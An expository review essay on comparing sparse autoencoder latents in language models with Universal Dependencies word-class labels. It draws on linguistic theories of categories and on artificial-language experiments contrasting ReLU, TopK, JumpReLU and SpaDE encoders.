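# When sparse features in language models do not match treebank categories: are the features at fault, or the categories?

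## Sparse features, treebank labels and the ways they can disagree

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into units that a person can examine one at a time. Some units respond to a topic or a tone, and some appear to respond to points of grammar. Linguists have a much older set of grammatical categories, which they have applied by hand in treebanks, collections of sentences labelled with each word's class and its place in the sentence structure. A researcher who suspects that a unit stands for "determiner" (the class of "the", "a" and "this") can therefore check it against the labelled determiners in a treebank. Often the two do not match. The unit may be a poor guide to what the model has learned, or "determiner" may be a less solid category than grammar books suggest, and the mismatch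 alone does not show which.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property corresponds to a particular combination of neurons, and each neuron contributes to many combinations. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the individual properties from the activations.

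Take an activation z, a list of d numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result and replaces every negative value with zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

h(z) = ReLU(z W_enc + b_enc)

The output h(z) has m entries, and m is much larger than d. Each entry is one latent. A latent with the value zero is off at that token, and a latent with a positive value fires, more or less strongly. All m latents together make up the autoencoder's dictionary. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents alone:

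ẑ = h(z) W_dec + b_dec

Each row of W_dec belongs to one latent and is a direction in the space of activations. The rebuilt activation ẑ is the sum of the directions of all the latents that fire, each multiplied by the strength of its firing, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a large body of text:

L(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖₂² + α ‖h(z)‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the values of all the latents, weighted by α. Shu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. A higher α leaves fewer latents active at each token and makes the reconstruction worse.

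The L1 penalty has a side effect: it pushes down the values even of latents that ought to fire strongly. The TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the K largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero:

h(z) = TopK((z − b_pre) W_enc)

Here b_pre is another learned constant. K fixes in advance how many latents may take part in rebuilding each activation.

These formulas contain no term for grammar. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure. A latent for determiners will form only if it helps to reconstruct activations with few active latents. Suppose the activations at "the", "this" and "my" share a large component. One latent for that component lowers the loss, whatever grammarians call the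 three words. If "the" is frequent enough for its own direction to lower the loss, training may instead produce a latent for that word alone.

Shu and colleagues call the units of the dictionary "features", as many papers do, but this usage conflates latents with features. A latent is a unit produced by one training run, with one choice of m and of α or K. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents. A latent may not correspond to a feature even if it has a neat description, so the correspondence is a hypothesis in each case. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which autoencoders for trained language models and for models with randomised weights got similar overall interpretability scores in several settings. Those scores therefore need not reflect anything the model has learned. Linguists also use "feature" for grammatical properties such as number and tense,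 whether or not any network represents them.

### What Universal Dependencies supplies

A treebank needs an annotation scheme, the written rules for choosing labels. The most widely used scheme is Universal Dependencies (UD), which has one set of labels for all languages. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory behind it. By November 2020, the project had 183 treebanks for 104 languages.

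UD assigns every word to one of 17 classes. Most are familiar from school grammar, but UD also separates proper nouns from common nouns, auxiliaries from main verbs, and determiners and numerals from adjectives. There are also classes for punctuation, symbols and anything that fits nowhere else. A word can carry grammatical features as well, such as Number=Plur on "houses". The words in a sentence form a tree, in which every word except the root attaches to another word, its head, by one of 37 relations. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", "chased" is the root. "Dog" attaches to it as subject, "cat" as object and "room" as an oblique modifier, while each "the" attaches to its noun.

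De Marneffe and colleagues describe UD's design as "a very subtle compromise" between six aims. UD should give a reasonable analysis of each language, bring out parallels between languages, be quick and consistent to annotate, be understandable to non-linguists, allow accurate computer parsing, and serve tasks such as machine translation and the extraction of facts from text. They remark that it is very easy to think of a change that improves the scheme on one of these aims, but difficult to find one that does so while still meeting the other five. Manning had earlier described the design in much the same way in *The Case for Universal Dependencies*.

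UD's aims are a reason for caution when using its labels to grade latents. Only two of them, a reasonable analysis and parallels across languages, concern the languages themselves. The other four concern the people and programs that work with the labels. Training a model to predict text does not reward labels that are easy to apply or that a schoolteacher can follow, so there is little reason to expect a latent to agree with a label that was chosen for convenience.

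Swedish has a marker *att*, comparable to English "to" before a verb. It cannot follow *kunde* ("could"), must follow *gillade* ("liked"), and is optional after *började* ("began"). *Kunde* is therefore an auxiliary and *gillade* a main verb, while *började* is between the two, perhaps changing from one class to the other. The annotator must still label *började* as one or the other, and de Marneffe and colleagues concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and distorts the linguistic reality. If a latent for auxiliaries fired weakly on *började*, it might describe Swedish better than the label does.

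Treebank designers may also choose a label because it is useful. In "the healthy", the adjective stands where a noun normally stands, but UD still labels it an adjective. De Marneffe and colleagues argue that a word class fully predictable from the word's role in the sentence would add no information, since the tree already records the role. That policy is sensible for a treebank, but a language model may represent "healthy" in this position much as it represents a noun.

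None of this makes UD arbitrary as a whole. De Marneffe and colleagues defend it as a coherent theory rather than only a tool for annotation, and its word classes as widely attested in the world's languages. Its labels are a serious standard of comparison, but some have much better support than others.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Precision and recall measure how well a latent fits a label. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on words with the label. Recall is the share of words with the label on which the latent fires.

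In an invented example, a corpus contains 1,000 determiners and 500 possessives such as "my" and "your", which its annotation scheme labels as possessive pronouns. A latent that fires on 600 of the determiners and nothing else has precision 1 and recall 0.6 for the determiner label. If another latent fires on the remaining 400, the dictionary has a split, meaning that several latents correspond to one label. A latent that fires on all 1,000 determiners and all 500 possessives has recall 1 and precision 1,000/1,500, or 0.67, for the determiner label. This is a merger, in which one latent corresponds to several labels.

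Suppose next that a latent fires on the 400 determiners and 250 possessives that open a sentence. Its precision for determiners is 0.62 and its recall is 0.4. It covers only part of each label, which makes it a cross-cut. The remaining kind of mismatch is a gap. Either no latent matches a label (for example, nothing in the dictionary picks out possessives), or a latent fires reliably on a sentence pattern that the scheme doesn't label.

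If the scheme counted possessives as determiners, the corpus would have 1,500 determiners. The latents would still fire in the same places, but their scores would change.

| Where the latent fires (invented numbers) | Possessives labelled as pronouns | Possessives labelled as determiners |
|---|---|---|
| 600 determiners | precision 1, recall 0.6: part of a split | precision 1, recall 0.4: part of a split |
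| 1,000 determiners and 500 possessives | precision 0.67, recall 1: merger | precision 1, recall 1: match |
| 400 determiners and 250 possessives | precision 0.62, recall 0.4: cross-cut | precision 1, recall 0.43: part of a split |

Universal Dependencies (UD) itself classes possessives as pronouns in some languages and determiners in others. Its English *PRON* page lists "my" as a pronoun, with the features Case=Gen and Poss=Yes, while its French *DET* page lists *mon*, *ma* and *mes*, the words for "my", as determiners. According to UD's cross-language *DET* guideline, determiners typically inflect like adjectives and agree with their noun, and possessives pass such tests only in some languages. The two languages are treated differently because French *mon* becomes *ma* or *mes* to agree with its noun, whereas English "my" never changes.

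But inflection is only one possible test. Universal Dependencies' *Uppsala Group on Determiners and Pronouns* (2015) gives a simplified rule under which a word that replaces a noun phrase is a pronoun and a word that modifies one is a determiner. By this rule, "my" in "my book" would be a determiner. An older cross-language page, Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, does list "my" as a determiner, and the archived English *PRON* page says the possessives might yet move to that class. The current cross-language *PRON* guideline says the border between pronouns and determiners is not always clear.

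Treebanks that use Universal Dependencies (UD) differ, even within English, in whether they label possessives such as "my" as pronouns or determiners. UD's *Treebank Statistics* list 3,492 possessives in the English treebank GUM, all of them pronouns. In ParTUT, also English, they list 648, of which 640 are determiners, including "my". In the French treebank GSD, they list 4,358, all but 11 of them determiners. A latent that fires on "the", "this" and "my" would therefore seem to merge determiners and pronouns to a researcher using GUM, but would look like an almost perfect match for the determiner category to one using ParTUT.

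This does not show that the latent is right and GUM is wrong. Someone who can choose the annotation scheme after looking at the latent can turn many mismatches into matches, so the resulting agreement proves very little. Deciding which is right requires some evidence from outside the comparison.

### Probes and interventions

One source of such evidence is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations or from the latents. If a probe on the original activations separates determiners from possessives but no latent does, the model represents the distinction and the dictionary has failed to isolate it. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing probes on the activations and on the latents, using the same labelled data for both. They also warn that information may be present even when the expected latent is inactive, because a dictionary can spread one property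 over several latents, or a specialised latent can activate in place of a broader one in some cases.

Probes also have weaknesses. They can detect properties that the model does not use, and they take their categories from the labels in their training data. A probe would learn to separate "my" from "the" if trained on GUM's labels, and to group them if trained on ParTUT's. It would probably succeed at both, since a short word list is enough for either task, so its success would be weak evidence about grammar. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that a supposed grammatical feature follow the grammatical contrast when the words change, which in practice means testing on words absent from the training data.

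Interventions test whether the model uses a feature. The researcher changes an activation inside the model, for example by switching off a latent, and observes whether the output changes. If the model uses the latent for determiners, switching it off after "the" should change the odds that a noun comes next.

The edit needs some care, because the autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Call the remainder e, so that z = ẑ + e. A researcher who edits the latents and feeds the decoder's output back into the model also deletes e, and the deletion may do damage that has nothing to do with the latent in question. The remedy is to add only the change to the original activation. With h for the latents before the edit and h′ for the latents after it:

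z′ = z + (h′ − h) W_dec

Even a clean edit can mislead about how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction combined two components. The first was correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the second affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried a signal from the first to the second and changed the model's answer by a route the model had not used before. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may use a feature and still perform well without it if a second pathway performs the same function. An intervention with good controls shows what the manipulation causes, but explaining how the undisturbed model works takes further evidence.

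### Where a mismatch can come from

Suppose a researcher scores a latent for determiners against the GUM treebank and finds that it also fires on possessives. The disagreement may be due to the model, the dictionary, the measuring procedure, the annotation scheme, or the theory of categories behind the scheme.

If the model does not separate the two classes, it may be too small or its training text too limited. But a very good model might also group them, because it has to predict the next word, and a noun or an adjective is likely to follow both "my" and "the". A mismatch that originates in the model is therefore not always a shortcoming of the model.

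If the model does represent the distinction, the dictionary may not capture it clearly. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a search for a grammatical distinction can fail for several reasons, including the dictionary's constraints, its training data and the encoder. The choice of settings can matter a great deal. In one experiment they report, on synthetic data with 128 known features, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features with K set to 20 but 23.4% with K set to 50. Those figures do not apply to real language models, where nobody knows the true list of features.

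Measuring a match also involves choosing which layer to examine, whether to score single latents or groups, and how strongly a latent must fire to count as on. In another invented case, the latent has values above 5 on determiners and below 2 on possessives. It merges the two categories if the threshold is zero, but matches GUM's determiners exactly if the threshold is 3.

The annotation scheme is at fault when a defensible change to its rules would remove the mismatch, as a change to ParTUT's treatment of "my" would here. A mismatch that comes from the theory of categories would survive any such change. UD rests on the assumption that every word in every language belongs to one of its classes, and moving "my" from one class to another leaves that assumption in place. De Marneffe and colleagues describe these classes in terms of typical members, with words for things at the centre of the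 nouns and "destruction" further out, but UD labels them all NOUN. Other theories do not share UD's assumption. Construction grammar, for example, starts from learned pairings of form and function. A different theory can also lead to a different scheme. *Linguistic Typology Meets Universal Dependencies* derives another set of dependency labels from principles of language comparison while trying to keep UD's practical virtues.

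Several of these causes can operate at once, and they call for different responses. A fault in the dictionary or the measurement is a reason to build a better dictionary or a better test, and has no bearing on grammar. A fault in the scheme is a reason to relabel. The latents give linguists grounds to reconsider the categories only if the theory is at fault, and showing that requires ruling out the simpler explanations. For each disagreement between latents and treebank labels, we therefore need to ask which of the five causes produced it and what evidence could distinguish them.

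## What theories of grammar expect a learner to represent

A mismatch between latents and treebank labels can count against the theory behind the labels only if another theory of grammar predicts it. Since long before language models, linguists have disagreed about whether a speaker of English has a category of adjectives or just knows which words can go in which positions. Most of them were writing about people, so the predictions about latents are inferences from their views.

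### Why a learner might need broad categories

A speaker who learns that "simony" is a colour and a "blurk" is a kind of object immediately knows roughly what "a simony blurk" would be. The speaker has never met the phrase, so this knowledge has to come from something more general. The traditional answer is a rule with variables, under which any adjective can precede any noun. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) use this example in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* to introduce that view, which they go on to reject.

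Broad categories also reduce how much a learner has to store. In an invented language with 10,000 nouns and 20 positions where a noun can stand, a learner who recorded every noun separately for every position would store 200,000 facts. A learner who files each word under "noun" and learns the 20 positions once for the whole category needs only 10,020. This learner stores one more fact for each new noun and can then use it in all 20 positions.

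Agreement seems to require something similar. In "the teacher who met the students is smart", an example from *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023), the verb agrees with "teacher" even though "students" is nearer. Choosing "is" over "are" requires knowing which word is the subject and whether it is singular, and the choice would be the same if the subject were a made-up noun like "blurk". *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which networks learned long-distance agreement just by being trained to predict words. Such networks must carry some information about subjects and number, but this is not evidence that they carry all 17 of UD's word classes.

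Linguists of very different schools agree that words fall into groups that behave alike, but they disagree about why. In the lecture *Lexical Categories*, DeLancey (2001) calls it a basic empirical fact that the meaningful units of a language fall into categories according to their syntactic behaviour, although he opens with a warning that all grammars leak.

Generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, explains sentences by abstract rules and holds that part of this system is innate. Within that tradition, Mark Baker defends universal word classes in *Lexical Categories* (2003). He defines three of them by syntactic properties. A verb can take a subject by itself, as in "Chris fell". A noun can refer, so we can ask whether this is the same teacher as yesterday. An adjective has neither property, so English needs "is" to connect "hungry" to "Chris". Baker draws on languages from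 every continent, including Japanese, Mohawk and Chichewa, and argues that the surface differences have a single underlying source. In his view, all languages have essentially the same distinction between nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Baker's theory yields a prediction about latents only if we assume that a language model learns the categories he ascribes to human speakers and that an autoencoder gives each category its own latent. His argument guarantees neither. His categories also differ from UD's. UD separates proper nouns from common nouns, while Baker's definition of a noun, which is based on reference, groups "Chris" with "teacher". A single latent for both would fit Baker's theory, but a researcher scoring it against UD would count it as merging two categories.

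### Croft's objection to word classes

Linguists usually identify a word class by its distribution, the positions in which its members can occur. The common tests for English adjectives are whether a word can come before a noun, follow a form of "be", be modified by "very" and form a comparative. Grammar books call the following four words adjectives.

| Word | Before a noun | After "be" | With "very" | Comparative |
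|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | yes: "the happy boy" | yes: "the boy is happy" | yes | yes: "happier" |
| afraid | no | yes: "the boy is afraid" | yes | yes: "more afraid" |
| asleep | no | yes: "the boy is asleep" | no | no |
| mere | yes: "a mere boy" | no | no | no |

No single test picks out exactly the words that grammarians call adjectives. "Happy" and "mere" can stand before a noun, but "afraid" and "asleep" cannot. "Happy", "afraid" and "asleep" can follow "be" and "mere" cannot, but phrases such as "in bed" and "a teacher" can follow it too. Of the four words, only "happy" and "afraid" can follow "very", but so can adverbs such as "often".

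In *Radical Construction Grammar* (2001), the linguist William Croft accuses his colleagues of "methodological opportunism". He argues that they know in advance which class they want and choose the tests that produce it. A grammarian who wants to count "afraid" as an adjective relies on the fact that it can follow "be" and treats its failure before a noun as an exception. For "mere", the same grammarian relies on its position before a noun and treats its failure after "be" as the exception. In a 2007 reply to a critic, Croft restated the point that no principle fixed in advance determines which constructions should define the word classes.

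Using every test does not help much. With t yes-or-no tests, there are 2^t possible patterns of results, which is 16 for four tests and more than a million for 20. Real words show only a small part of these patterns, but the four words in the table already show four different ones. A linguist who treated each pattern as a class would have a great many small classes, few of which would resemble anything in a grammar book.

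Croft therefore gives up the idea that a language has one set of word classes. In a passage of the book that Itkonen quotes in a critique, Croft describes a speaker's grammatical knowledge as knowledge of constructions, of words, and of the mapping between the two. The table above shows a small part of such a mapping. Traditional grammarians look for rows similar enough to group together, whereas Croft treats each column as a category in its own right, made up of the words that can fill one position in one construction. A word belongs to a separate category for each position it can fill.

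Croft says that categories defined by a construction may have sharp boundaries. Few speakers, for example, would hesitate to reject "afraid" before a noun. He denies only that such categories sort words into classes. He attributes the familiar parts of speech to universal tendencies that limit how distributions vary between languages. On this view, the labels "noun" and "adjective" have no meaning that carries over from one language to another, so comparing languages requires concepts made for that purpose, as Martin Haspelmath has also argued.

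If a model's features followed this theory, one latent might fire on whatever modifies a following noun, including "happy", "mere", and "stone" in "stone wall". Another might fire on whatever follows "be", including "happy", "afraid" and "in bed". Both would be cross-cuts when scored against UD's label for adjectives.

Tracking such positions helps a language model predict the next word whichever theory is right, because the words likely to follow "the happy" differ from those likely to follow "the boy is happy". Finding latents for positions would therefore be weak evidence for Croft. The evidence would be stronger if researchers searched carefully for a latent, or group of latents, that covered adjectives in both positions and extended to new ones, and found none.

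Croft's critics can reply that, for someone who accepts Baker's definitions, the tests are only symptoms of an underlying property, so "afraid" can be an adjective even if something else keeps it from standing before nouns. This reply works only if the something else is a real explanation, since otherwise it is the opportunism that Croft complains of. There is also a difficulty with giving constructions priority over categories. Itkonen finds the distinction between them dubious because Croft repeatedly traces both to a single process of categorisation. A learner can hardly recognise "the happy boy" and "a mere child" as instances of one construction without already treating "boy" and "child" as alike in some way. If the two kinds of knowledge develop together, a model might well have both latents for positions and latents for broad classes.

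### Frequency, similarity and particular words

Construction grammarians generally start, as Croft does, from learned pairings of form and function, which can be as small as a word or as abstract as a sentence pattern. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* lists the word "banana", the idiom "jog someone's memory", the pattern in "the more I think about it, the less I know", and the ditransitive pattern in "he baked her a muffin". This range leaves no clear line between vocabulary and grammar.

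In usage-based linguistics, speakers build these pairings from the expressions they encounter. In a later paper, *Lineage-based linguistics*, Croft summarises Joan Bybee's 1985 model, which stores word forms and connects them by similarities of sound and meaning. The model links "walked" to other words that end in the same sound and to words that refer to the past. The past tense is the pattern formed by all these links, and the model has no separate rule for it.

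Bybee and others have shown that two kinds of frequency matter in such a system: token frequency, the number of times a particular form occurs, and type frequency, the number of different forms that follow a pattern. Suppose a learner hears "went" 1,000 times and regular past tenses 1,000 times, spread over 300 verbs. The repetitions of "went" strengthen the memory of one word, whereas the 300 verbs give the learner a pattern to extend to new verbs.

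Usage-based linguists also expect speakers to store specific expressions as well as the general patterns they follow. In generative grammar, an expression that a general rule covers does not need to be stored separately. Ronald Langacker, whose work helped to found the usage-based approach, disagrees. As Croft explains, a network of the kind Langacker proposes can contain both the pattern of subject, verb and object and an instance of it, such as "I love you". On this view, a dictionary with one latent for determiners in general and another for "the" would reflect how grammar is organised, whereas a researcher who expected one latent per category would consider the split redundant.

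Adele Goldberg, one of the founders of construction grammar, has studied why speakers avoid some expressions that rules permit. Weissweiler, Goldberg and colleagues give the examples "the tall winds hit the afraid boy" and "explain him the problem", which follow general patterns of English but sound wrong. They argue that people judge a phrase unnatural when a more conventional way of saying the same thing exists, such as "high winds" for "tall winds" or "the frightened boy" for "the afraid boy". On this account, speakers avoid these phrases because they know what others usually say, whereas a grammarian would list them as exceptions.

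Conventions of this kind also restrict the open positions, or slots, in constructions. "She told them something" is fine, but "she proclaimed them something" is odd, because the construction usually takes verbs that do not sound Latinate. "Calmer" is an ordinary comparative, but "benter" is doubtful even though "bent" has only one syllable. The labels "verb" and "adjective" are too coarse to describe these restrictions. Linguists whose work Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues review also study meaning slot by slot, grouping the verbs that occur in "V the hell out of" or the nouns that occur in "many a NOUN". Each resulting category belongs to a single construction.

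A usage-based account must also explain the "simony blurk". A usage-based linguist can say that the speaker has encountered similar words, such as "red" and "green", in front of many different nouns and extends the pattern to "simony" by analogy. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions behave almost like rules, as a limiting case. They add that even colour words do not combine by a simple rule of meaning, since green tea is more yellow than green and a green card is a permit to live in the United States. Those examples are good evidence against a general rule for interpreting such phrases. They are weaker evidence against a category of adjectives than "the afraid boy" is, because "green" stands before "tea" and "card" where the syntactic rule would put it.

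The two explanations make different predictions about a new word. If the learner assigns "blurk" to a general noun category, the word should immediately behave like a noun everywhere. If the learner extends patterns by similarity, "blurk" should do better in slots that many different nouns have filled, especially if those nouns resemble it. Misra and Mahowald, cited by Weissweiler and colleagues, removed every instance of a rare construction from a language model's training text. The model still learned a good deal about the construction, with help from related ones that remained. A grammar made of isolated constructions could not explain this result, but a network of related constructions or a set of shared broad categories could.

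Croft has since moved away from similarity as the basis of categories. In *Lineage-based linguistics* he compares them to biological species. Biologists define a species by which organisms breed with one another, because two species can look alike and one species can vary a great deal. Croft proposes that copying holds a grammatical category together in much the same way. Speakers reuse forms they have heard or used before, and the category is the history of those uses. If he is right, no single speaker's memory or language model contains the whole category. Latents that group words by similarity could describe what a model has learned but reveal little about the category's history.

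### The case against scoring models on UD

The choice between these theories affects what a score against UD can mean. Weissweiler and colleagues observe that agreement with UD became the usual measure of syntax in language technology after Hewitt and Manning found in 2019 that the language model BERT represented UD's trees to some extent. They think the measure can mislead because UD assumes a universal set of grammatical relations, which they reject, citing Croft, and because its annotators are inconsistent about uncommon patterns such as idioms and constructions without a head. In "thirty miles an hour", for example, construction grammarians find no word on which the others depend, but a UD tree requires one. A model that represented the phrase correctly according to construction grammarians could therefore score lower against UD.

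The two reasons differ in scope. Inconsistent labels on rare patterns cannot explain a mismatch over "the" and "my", which are among the most common words in English. The objection to universal relations applies to the whole scheme, but it depends on Croft's argument. Weissweiler and colleagues also grant that UD is closer to their approach than purely formal schemes are, because its annotations depend partly on meaning. Their paper reviews how researchers evaluate language models and does not compare latents with labels.

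Dentella and colleagues compared language models with fixed labels that marked each sentence as acceptable or unacceptable, and the models did badly. Hu and colleagues took the human judgements from that same study and found that they correlated strongly with graded scores based on the probabilities that models gave to the sentences. Hu and colleagues changed both the standard and the method of reading the models' judgements, so the improvement may not be due to the graded standard alone. Even so, this is a reason not to treat a yes-or-no label as the truth about a sentence when people's judgements vary by degree. Juzek found such variation even for example sentences from linguistics textbooks, which one might expect to be clear cases.

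### Graded behaviour does not prove a graded category

The English grammarian Bas Aarts, whose criticism Croft replied to in 2007, accepts that some adjectives are better examples than others but maintains that the classes have boundaries. He distinguishes two kinds of gradience. The first is within a class. For example, "happy" has more of the properties of adjectives than "mere" does. The second is between classes, when a word has properties of both. He thinks the second kind is real but less common than linguists often claim. A *Times Higher Education* review of his book *Syntactic Gradience* (2008) describes his procedure as "weighing up the evidence" when the tests conflict.

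A simplified version of the procedure is a count. Write n_A(w) for the number of tests for class A that the word w passes. Then:

w belongs to A rather than B if n_A(w) > n_B(w)

Membership in A is all-or-nothing, but members with a higher n_A(w) are better examples. In the table of adjectives, "happy" scores 4, "afraid" 3, and "asleep" and "mere" 1 each. "Mere" has no plural or past tense, so it scores 0 on those tests for nouns and verbs, and its one point is enough to make it an adjective, though a poor example of one.

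Croft's objection also applies to the count, because the totals depend on which tests are listed and on weighting them equally. If the only tests were "very" and the comparative, "asleep" and "mere" would score zero, and there would be no reason to call them adjectives. But Aarts does show that a class can have a sharp boundary even when some members pass more tests than others, which matters for any argument from graded latents.

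Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate how good various examples of a category were. People gave graded ratings even for categories with exact definitions, such as "odd number". They judged 3 a better odd number than 447, although no one thinks that 447 is any less odd. The ratings must have reflected something else, perhaps familiarity or ease of recognition. Graded ratings for nouns or adjectives therefore cannot show whether these categories have sharp boundaries, since both sharp and graded categories can produce them.

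Durvasula (2020), in *O gradience, whence do you come?*, extends the reasoning to linguistic behaviour in general. Perception, articulation and word retrieval probably all vary by degree, and all affect what people say and accept. A grammar with strict categories would therefore produce graded behaviour as readily as one with graded categories.

The same problem arises with latents. An ordinary latent can take any positive value, so its strength will vary from token to token even if the category behind it is sharp. Suppose a latent fires strongly on "happy" and weakly on "mere". The model may represent "mere" as a marginal adjective, or "mere" may be rarer, or other latents may account for more of its activation. The experiment with odd numbers suggests using a latent for a property with an exact definition, such as whether a word begins with a capital letter, as a control. A researcher could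 measure how much that latent's strength varies with word frequency. Only variation beyond that level in the adjective latent would be a reason to think that the adjective category itself is graded.

### What the theories predict about latents

Counting the latents for each category is the least useful of the possible tests. A usage-based linguist expects both broad and narrow latents, so hardly any count would refute the theory. A defender of universal categories can attribute a category's split across several latents to the autoencoder, because its training can produce some of the same patterns for reasons unrelated to grammar.

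Whether latents are shared across constructions is more informative, because Baker and Croft directly disagree about it. A good test would use words absent from the autoencoder's training text and check whether the latents that fire on them in one position also fire on them in another. Word frequency distinguishes Bybee's and Goldberg's views from Baker's, but only if the comparison holds typicality constant, because common words are often typical members of their class and either property could make a latent fire more strongly.

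| | Universal categories (Baker) | Sharp classes with unequal members (Aarts) | Categories specific to constructions (Croft) | Usage-based networks (Goldberg, Bybee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of latents per category | one, or a small group that acts together | one, or a small group that acts together | no general latent; one for each slot | a broad latent alongside narrower ones for frequent words and phrases |
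| Sharing across constructions | full: the same latent fires wherever the class occurs | full, except where a word fails a test for its class | little beyond what similar slots have in common | partial, and greater between related constructions |
| Activation strength and typicality | no link expected; any link comes from other causes | stronger on typical members, with a clear drop at the edge of the class | no general typicality; clear differences between words that fit the slot and words that do not | stronger on typical members, with a gradual decline and no clear edge |
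| Dependence on word frequency | none once the model has learned the word's class | none once the model has learned the word's class | no specific prediction from the slots alone | strong: frequent words get latents of their own, and slots with many different fillers extend most easily to new words |

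## Artificial languages whose categories are known in advance

Artificial languages can show how often an autoencoder misses a category that is certainly there, which is useful to know before testing these predictions on English. The researcher writes the grammar, so every word's class is correct by design and no annotator has to decide which class "my" belongs to. If a latent fails to match a class, the cause must be the model, the dictionary or the measurement, not the annotation scheme or the theory behind it.

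### Word classes in a small transformer

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, used an English-like language with subject-verb-object order. Its sentences come from a probabilistic grammar, which is a list of rules, each with a probability, for replacing one symbol with others. In an invented example, a noun phrase becomes a determiner and a noun 70% of the time and a noun alone 30% of the time, and the noun is then replaced by a word from a fixed list. A program applies the rules until only words remain, and the rules it applied show the class of every word.

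Menon and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of this language and of two simpler formal languages. They often found interpretable latents, but the results depended heavily on the training set-up. Some latents that correlated with a property of the input had no causal effect on the model's computation.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, used the same grammar to compare types of autoencoder. They trained small transformers with two layers and activations of 128 numbers, then trained autoencoders with 256 latents on activations from the middle of the network. When they plotted the activations along the three directions of greatest variation, the parts of speech formed visible clusters. The model had learned to separate the classes, although it was trained only to predict words.

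Hindupur and colleagues scored each latent by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 only if the latent fires on every member of the class and on nothing else. A latent with precision 0.67 and recall 1, like the one described earlier that merges determiners and possessives, has an F1 of 0.8.

They compared four types of sparse autoencoder: ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU (a variant of ReLU in which each latent has a learned threshold) and SpaDE, their own distance-based design. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best level of sparsity varied by part of speech. TopK needed a different K to reconstruct each part of speech well. All three standard types had latents that fired together across different parts of speech.

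For the standard types, Hindupur and colleagues searched over settings and reported the ones that best matched the true classes, results they describe as a best case. They kept SpaDE's settings from earlier experiments, so the tuning did not favour it. A researcher studying English has no true classes to tune against, only treebank labels whose correctness is in dispute.

The standard autoencoders still preserved the classes, however. With all four types, words from different classes produced largely different patterns across the whole set of latents. Scoring latents one at a time would have underestimated how much the dictionaries preserved.

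### The shape each encoder assumes

Hindupur and colleagues attribute these differences to the regions of activation space in which latents can fire. The encoder determines what shapes these regions can take, and a latent can match a class exactly only if its region can contain the whole class and nothing else.

A ReLU latent has its own weights w and constant b. It fires at activation z when

z · w + b > 0

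If activations had only two numbers, the points that satisfy this condition would lie on one side of a straight line. With 128 numbers, the line becomes a flat boundary, and the latent fires on every point on one side of it. JumpReLU's learned threshold moves the boundary but leaves it flat. Both types therefore suit classes that a flat boundary can separate from all the others.

Hindupur and colleagues also tested classes with a different shape. They made six clusters of points around a centre, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any far cluster from the rest. The near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones, so a line with a near cluster on the side where a feature fires has at least one far cluster there too. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one.

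In a TopK autoencoder, a latent fires only if its value is among the K highest. Doubling an activation's distance from the centre doubles all these values without changing their order, so distance doesn't affect which latents fire. The region where a given latent fires is therefore one or more wedges spreading out from the centre. Such regions suit classes that lie in different directions, but they cannot separate two classes that lie in the same direction at different distances.

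A fixed K also works well only if every class needs the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK accounted for 80% of the variation within a cluster only when K was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions. The parts of speech in the artificial language also varied along different numbers of dimensions, so no single K suited them all.

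SpaDE gives each latent a prototype, a point w in activation space, and measures how far the activation lies from it:

y = −λ‖z − w‖²

Here λ is a learned scale. A function called sparsemax then adds the same number to every y value and replaces any negative results with zero. The number added is the one that makes the final values sum to 1. For example, if three latents have y values of −0.2, −0.5 and −2, the number added is 0.85 and the latents take the values 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The third latent is off because its prototype is too far away. The number of active latents can vary from token to token, and each latent fires only in the area around its prototype. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both near and far clusters.

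| Encoder | Where a latent fires | Classes it suits | Classes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | those a flat boundary can cut off | those surrounded by other classes |
| TopK | in wedges spreading from a centre | those in different directions, with equal numbers of dimensions | those that differ only in distance, or need more than K latents |
| SpaDE | near a prototype | compact clusters, far apart | those that distance does not separate |

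All four types had similar reconstruction errors on the six clusters, so a low error is not evidence that the encoder's assumption fits the data.

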